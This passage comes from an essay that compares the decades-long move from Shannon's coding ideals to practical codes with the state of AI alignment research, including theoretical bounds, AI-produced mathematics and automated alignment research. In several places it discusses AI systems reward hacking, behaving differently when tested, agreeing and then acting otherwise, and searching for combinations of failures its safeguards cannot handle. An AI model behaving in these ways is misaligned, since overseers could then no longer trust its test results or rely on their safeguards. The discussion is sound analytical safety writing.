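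In coding, a receiver that detected a bad block could often ask for it again, and losing one block rarely did serious damage. Alignment partly shares this advantage so far. Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples of reward hacking are benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. But Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* treats alignment as the problem of dealing with effects on the world that are unknown in size and that nobody can interrupt. The trial and error that produced turbo codes would be too dangerous for systems with such effects. Today's mostly harmless failures don't show whether future systems will be like that, because they come from systems whose effects people can still interrupt.

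### Limits on agreement

Shannon's converse told engineers when there was little left to gain. Alignment has no comparable converse, although several recent theorems prove narrower limits.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as reaching agreement. A group of N agents, both people and AI systems, exchange messages about M objectives. They succeed if, with high probability, their expected values for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that in the hardest cases they must exchange at least on the order of

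M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, however intelligent they are.

Suppose 100 agents have to agree on ten objectives to within 0.001. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula gives about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. For 8 billion people, it gives roughly 100 gigabytes per person. The limit therefore matters mainly when the group or the list of objectives is very large, so Nayebi recommends that people agree on a short list of values.

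A stronger bound also grows with the number of possible situations, which doubles with each yes-or-no fact needed to describe a situation. This bound applies to a narrower class of conversations, in which each message changes the evidence only by a limited factor and the agents first construct shared starting beliefs in a particular way. For this class, Nayebi gives a procedure that comes fairly close to the bound.

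The agents in these proofs are ideal reasoners, and none of them lies. Nayebi argues that real agents would find agreement even harder. But the bounds are for the most difficult objectives and starting beliefs, and real human values might be easier to agree on. Shannon's converse applies to the particular channel an engineer has, while Nayebi's bounds show only that some difficult cases exist. Agreement is also different from alignment, since everyone could agree on the wrong value, or an AI system could agree and then act differently.

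Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power. For two such agents and a single objective, his upper bound on one procedure's running time exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, but this does not show that every procedure is slow. Another theorem gives a lower bound for agents that learn about each other by sampling. They can need on the order of e^D samples to find a sufficiently rare disagreement, where D is the number of possible situations. With only 100 situations, that is about 10⁴³ samples. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of situations. However, the theorem shows only that sampling can miss a rare danger, not that a system will exploit it. The risk of missing rare dangers is a good reason to search for them deliberately instead of testing at random.

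### Limits on fixed objectives

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a designer must provide to make an objective safe for an extremely capable agent. The objective scores only outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment. If the scores of different outcomes are independent, the number of bits must be at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))].

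V is the lowest average score that counts as safe. The much smaller v is roughly the score that would result if the agent optimized an objective unrelated to what people want. A capable agent cannot produce every outcome in every environment. The quantity p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that it could produce even the most attainable outcome.

With V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That is much less than the text used to train a language model, though nobody knows how much of that text is useful information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect the designer to need far more. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes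 in case most are unattainable. Nobody has measured the quantities needed to choose between these estimates.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best plan for its objective. The assumption that scores are independent is particularly strong, because it means an agent that learns one disaster is bad learns nothing about a similar disaster. An extended version of the theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not between them.

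Random codebooks are too long to write down, but Elias's much shorter tables of parity equations perform just as well on average. If human preferences have comparable structure, a safe objective could be much shorter than the theorem suggests. This is only an inference from the analogy, and nobody has shown that preferences have such structure.

Designers could avoid the theorem's conclusion by continuing to update the objective as they watch the agent act, or by limiting the agent's capabilities. Marklund and colleagues prove that under a mild condition, even a little information about people's preferences can make an agent useful if the agent optimizes weakly enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Their proof is nonconstructive, like Shannon's. But Shannon also gave a formula for capacity, and designers have no formula for how capable a system can safely be.

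Goldilocks' Law also weakens Soares's argument about rules of thumb. In this model, the perfect optimizer causes a catastrophe while a weaker one is useful, so an approximation can work even when the ideal does not.

Young proposes two further limits in ongoing work. The first comes from a proof that a simplified version of checking whether an AI has understood its own rules is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve such problems quickly in every case. Optimal decoding of arbitrary parity codes is also NP-hard, yet message passing works on codes designed for it. For the second limit, Young argues that no specification can contain all the information in an ambiguous concept such as harm. The argument does not show how much must be missing, or whether the missing part would matter.

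Many engineers mistook the cutoff rate for a general limit, and any of these results could be misread in the same way. The limit that Marklund and colleagues prove applies to fixed objectives that score outcomes, so it doesn't cover objectives that people keep correcting or systems trained to imitate human actions. It also doesn't directly cover the common practice of training a model for a limited time and then freezing it, because such a model isn't explicitly optimizing the objective when people use it.

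### Giving up the guarantee

Turbo and LDPC codes kept the long blocks and random-like structure of Shannon's ideal codes but gave up optimal decoding, and with it Shannon's guarantee that errors become rare at any rate below capacity. In comments published with Soares's replies, the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected something similar for alignment. He thought the methods people eventually use would have very simple cores, and the complicated parts of the theory would not carry over to real systems. Turbo decoding does have a simple central idea, which is that each decoder passes on only its new evidence.

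Engineers could give up the guarantee because they could measure how often the new decoders failed. Alignment researchers could reasonably do the same for tasks where tests resemble actual use and people can correct mistakes, such as drafting text that someone will check.

Rare failures are a problem even if an AI system has no hidden aims. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 10 million requests. A test with 3 million requests would have about a 74 percent chance of finding no failures, but at a billion requests a day the system would fail about 100 times daily. Turbo codes have a similar weakness in their error floors, but those failures usually damage a block of data.

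Voyager's engineers used an outer Reed-Solomon code to correct the errors that the first decoder left. Young's proposal for physical limits on AI systems has a similar purpose. Hardware would restrict a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software did. This could limit the damage a robot does, but it would be less useful against a system that acts by writing code or persuading people. The outer code also worked because the noise was not chosen to put more errors in one block than the code could correct. An AI system working against its safeguards might look for a combination of failures they could not handle.

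Giving up the guarantee is much harder to justify for systems that might behave differently when tested, because measurement can't replace it. A proof about an ideal version would not be enough either, since the approximation could fail in ways the ideal does not. Coding theorists eventually proved results about message passing itself, the decoder that engineers were running. The closest equivalent in alignment would be a theory of how training shapes a model's behavior in new situations. UK AISI hopes that learning theory will provide early indicators of failure, but its agenda presents this as a research goal.

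## How long the step from ideal to practice takes

In an imagined galactic encyclopedia entry quoted by Costello and Forney, the coding theorist Robert McEliece wrote that engineers came within 1 percent of the Shannon limit "within several decades" of 1948. The exact time depends on what counts as success. Forney's book on concatenated codes, which need only polynomial work to decode, appeared 18 years after Shannon's theorem. Turbo codes took 45 years, and the LDPC design with a threshold 0.0045 dB from the limit took 53. Polar codes, which had both a general proof and a manageable decoder, took 60 years to appear online and 61 to appear in a journal. By a lower standard, it took 23 years, when Linkabit had a fast Viterbi decoder.

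### Slow hardware, missing ideas and neglected ones

The delay in using Gallager's codes had roughly three parts. It took 12 years after Shannon's 1948 theorem for anyone to think of the codes. Using them in 1960 would have taken thousands of the era's computers. Circuits became about a million times faster between 1971 and 2006, or ten times faster roughly every six years. If the pace was similar in the 1960s, circuits took about 20 years to become 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Researchers returned to the codes around 1995, so the remaining 15 years or so were neglect.

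These figures could easily be wrong by a decade. Gallager's program decoded about 250 message bits per second on one mainframe, while the Pioneer 9 spacecraft sent at most 512 bits per second. A few mainframes could have kept up, or the ground station could have recorded the signal and decoded it later. So hardware was hardly an obstacle for slow links from deep space, yet Gallager's codes were neglected for more than 30 years. Hardware suitable for a cheap telephone modem was not ready until much later.

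The causes also overlap. Slow computers kept Gallager from measuring low error rates, which made it harder to see how good his codes were. If he had written his thesis on something else, we would attribute the whole 45 years before turbo codes to missing ideas, although engineers would have been in almost the same position. Hardware explains little of the delay for polar codes. They use the same combining steps as the Reed-Muller codes of 1954, but nobody before Arıkan had seen what those steps do to a channel.

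### Chess, encryption and proofs

Shannon's method for perfect chess, published in 1950, was hopeless in practice. He estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so a machine that examined a million per second would need more than 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years later by examining about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so an exhaustive search of 36 billion positions gets nearly seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Alpha-beta pruning can at best double this depth, to more than 13 moves.

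Programmers had known about alpha-beta pruning since the late 1950s, so hardware accounted for much of the delay in chess. A 1957 program for the IBM 704 searched fewer than 3,000 positions in about eight minutes, roughly 30 million times slower than Deep Blue.

In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked for a way to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could then have an outside company analyse its records without letting the company read them. Some existing schemes allowed multiplication of encrypted numbers, but none allowed both addition and multiplication without limit. Shannon had proved that good codes exist, but nobody knew whether such an encryption scheme was possible. It is now called fully homomorphic encryption, and Craig Gentry found the first plausible scheme in 2009.

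A simplified scheme from 2010 shows why this was hard. The secret key is an odd number, say 1001. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds a small number, the noise, to a large random multiple of 1001. The noise is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. The receiver divides by 1001 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. If two encrypted 1s have noise 11 and 9, their product leaves a remainder of 99, which is odd, so the receiver correctly reads a 1. Multiplying by another encrypted 1 with noise 11 raises the noise to 1089. That is more than 1001, so the remainder is 88, and the receiver wrongly reads a 0.

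Gentry solved this by running the decryption procedure on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with less noise, so the computation can continue. In a 2011 implementation, one refresh took up to half an hour. By 2016, another scheme took less than a tenth of a second. Hardware became less than ten times faster in those five years, so nearly all the gain came from better methods. Apple began using a limited form of homomorphic encryption on iPhones in 2024, 46 years after the question was posed.

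A third case began in 1992, when computer scientists proved the PCP theorem, named for probabilistically checkable proofs. It shows how to rewrite any mathematical proof so that a checker who reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is, will reject a false claim at least half the time. Repeating the check twenty times reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million. The same year, Joe Kilian showed how to use such proofs to convince someone, with a very short message, that a long computation was done correctly.

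The original methods for writing such proofs took far too much computation to be practical. In 2012 Srinath Setty and colleagues described a system that improved performance by 20 orders of magnitude. At a tenfold gain every six years, faster hardware alone would have taken about 120 years to match that improvement. The digital currency Zcash began using a related kind of proof in 2016, 24 years after the original result.

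Making an ideal practical sometimes means settling for something weaker, but not always. Engineers gave up optimal decoding to get turbo codes, and Deep Blue's programmers gave up perfect play. Homomorphic encryption and short proofs, however, have the property their designers originally wanted, although their security depends on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

### Ideals that are still waiting

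In 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal search method for problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs every possible program at once, gives shorter programs more time, and stops when one of them outputs a correct answer. It is slower than the fastest program for the problem by at most a constant factor, but the factor doubles with each bit of that program's length. If the fastest program has 100 bits and takes a microsecond, universal search could take about 40 quadrillion years. After 53 years, the method is still useful mainly in theory.

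Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that people can run it but can't understand how it works. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that the strongest version is impossible in general. They proposed a weaker standard, under which two programs of equal size that do the same thing must become indistinguishable after obfuscation. With unlimited computing power, an obfuscator can easily meet this standard by searching all programs of that size in alphabetical order and using the first that does the same thing, so both originals turn into the same program. Other researchers proposed a polynomial-time method in 2013, and in 2020 another group proposed one whose security rests on well-studied assumptions, but the known methods are still far too slow for ordinary software.

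| Ideal | Milestone | Years | Main causes of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes near capacity, 1948 | Polynomial decoding on paper, 1966 | 18 | Missing ideas |
| | Turbo codes, 1993 | 45 | Missing ideas, slow hardware, neglect |
| | Threshold 0.0045 dB from the limit, 2001 | 53 | Neglect, then missing ideas |
| | Polar codes, 2009 | 61 | Missing ideas |
| Perfect chess, 1950 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 47 | Mostly slow hardware |
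| Computing on encrypted data, 1978 | First construction, 2009 | 31 | Missing ideas |
| | Limited use on phones, 2024 | 46 | Cost of the first methods |
| Checkable proofs, 1992 | Zcash, 2016 | 24 | Cost of the first methods |
| Universal search, 1973 | None | 53 so far | Enormous constant factor |
| Program obfuscation, 2001 | None | 25 so far | Missing ideas, then cost |

The average time taken by completed cases is a poor estimate of how long alignment will take, because people remember successes and write their histories. Suppose every impractical ideal has a 2 percent chance of becoming practical each year, so that the average wait is 50 years. Fifty years after a group of these ideals appears, about 64 percent will have succeeded, after an average of only 21 years. That average excludes the slower ones, which haven't succeeded yet. An average of completed cases also excludes ideals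 that turn out to be impossible, like the strongest form of obfuscation.

The two unfinished cases in the table correct for this only slightly, since they are famous too. Nobody has a list of the ideal procedures that researchers proposed and then forgot. Delays of several decades are common even among the successes in the table, but we can't use it to estimate how likely success is.

### What AI has already shortened

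In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Polynomially many additions and multiplications are enough to calculate the determinant. The permanent has almost the same formula, but without the minus signs.

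Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports Anthropic's proof that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an n × n table grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but far more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes. Both proofs are available in the language Lean, so a computer can check them.

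The cost per result can be low. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, and *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that this costs $100 to $1,000 per result. By that paper's count, the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 6 percent of the roughly 4,000 it tried.

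OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal model also made progress in coding theory. It exponentially improved the bounds on how many codewords a binary code can have at any given minimum distance, which is the algebraists' old question. The computation for all ten results in that release cost about $2,000 in total, not including the work of writing them up.

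These results shorten the wait for a proof, but coding theorists had the central proof in 1948 and were waiting for codes they could build. A major proof can still have no practical use for engineers. Six weeks before the full Riemann proof, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, whose practical value Leech and colleagues rated as "none". The weaker version lets some algorithms work without random choices, but the versions that use random choices are already fast.

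Matrix multiplication is a better test because computers do it constantly. The school method takes on the order of n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models determined the best possible exponent, proving in October that n^(9/4) is achievable, up to arbitrarily small increases in the exponent, and in November that no method has a lower exponent. For n = 10,000, the number of steps falls from 10¹² to 10⁹. But the exponent ignores constant factors, so the new method is slower at that size if each of its steps takes more than 1,000 times as long.

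*Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the result to other specialists three weeks after the October release. Coding theory took 18 years to get from Shannon's proof to Forney's polynomial method. The comparison is loose, because an explicit algorithm can still be too slow to use.

In other cases there is little left to gain. OpenAI also proved that the Fourier transform, which computers use to split a signal into frequencies, needs about N√(log N) operations for N samples, compared with about N log N for the standard method. For a million samples, that is about 4.5 times fewer operations if constant factors are equal. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result applies to circuits in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Designers of such circuits can use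 the lower bound, like Shannon's converse, to know when to stop looking for large improvements.

AI might shorten the neglect of old ideas more than it shortens other delays. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, attributes much of AI's success in mathematics to persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields. The weaker Riemann result fits this description, since its paper describes the contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Someone with such a system in the 1980s could have asked it to recheck every decoding method that experts had once rejected as too slow. But the system would have had to avoid the mistake of Yeung's coding agent, which wrongly recorded that a line of search was exhausted.

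### When the statement is missing

All of these mathematical problems had precise statements before the AI systems started. But four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The match is easy to confirm for the weaker Riemann result, because its statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. People still have to decide whether a statement is the one they wanted, even when a computer has checked its proof.

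Until Shannon defined capacity in 1948, nobody could have set out to find a code that came close to it. With the definition, researchers could propose a code and measure by simulation how far it fell short. An AI system like today's would probably have found something like turbo codes much sooner than 1993, but it is far less clear that it would have thought of capacity. Much of alignment is still where coding was before 1948, since nobody can say precisely what a solution would have to satisfy.

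Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence that [current AI systems] can ask powerful questions". Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. He adds that companies want AI models that train more efficiently and perform better, and have needed little new theory to get them. This is a good argument that AI will speed up AI development. The argument is weaker for alignment, because a higher score helps only if the score measures the right thing.

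New concepts also take longer to judge than proofs. Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, has a chapter on how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. An AI system that learns from quick feedback would get very little of that feedback when developing new concepts.

The clearest 2026 evidence of AI doing alignment research comes from problems where attempts can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the benchmark scores to improve the method. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents'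 best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with human ideas did not help.

The agents could make progress so quickly because the benchmarks already existed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging." In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from conceptual work, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He expects AI agents to be able to take over much of the experimental part soon, but he counts benchmark design as conceptual work and says it is often the hardest part of current experimental work.

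Conceptual work can produce problems that AI systems could then work on. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, want to analyse a model's internal structure to estimate how often it will fail. Under their Matching Sampling Principle, roughly, these estimates should be at least as accurate as those from running the model on random inputs with the same amount of computation. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) says the principle has led to many concrete technical problems, and that progress on them has clarified the larger aims.

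The center hopes to estimate the rate of dangerous failures that are too rare to appear in tests, then train the model to lower that rate. This would resemble density evolution, which let designers predict without simulation when a decoder would fail. But density evolution relied on a known channel and a simple decoder, and the center's method is still a plan.

### Comparing the delays with AI forecasts

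In November 2026 Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, Patel introduced a debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) and reported that one debater, the researcher Ege Erdil, was more cautious than this. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The other debater, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent.

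Debate, the most developed of the idealized alignment proposals, dates from 2018. Turbo codes came 45 years after Shannon's theorem, and if debate took as long to become practical, it would be ready in 2063. The shortest delay in the table between an ideal and its use is 24 years, for short proofs. With that delay, debate would be ready in 2042. Both dates are later than Erdil's median, and much later than Patel's 2030.

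AI could bring these dates forward. According to Patel, the evaluation organization METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Debate was eight years old in 2026, so if it needed 45 years, as turbo codes did, it would have 37 left. At double speed, the remaining work would take until about 2045, and at ten times the speed, until about 2030. But if AI could not speed up a third of that work, such as deciding what a good human judgment is, it would take until about 2041 even if the rest went ten times as fast. These dates only illustrate how much the slowest part matters, since nobody knows how much work remains or whether debate will succeed.

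If Patel is right about every field, AI systems will also become good at posing the questions. People would then have to judge the answers without a benchmark or a Lean proof. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is dangerous in this situation, because people's judgment is flawed and they can miss errors.
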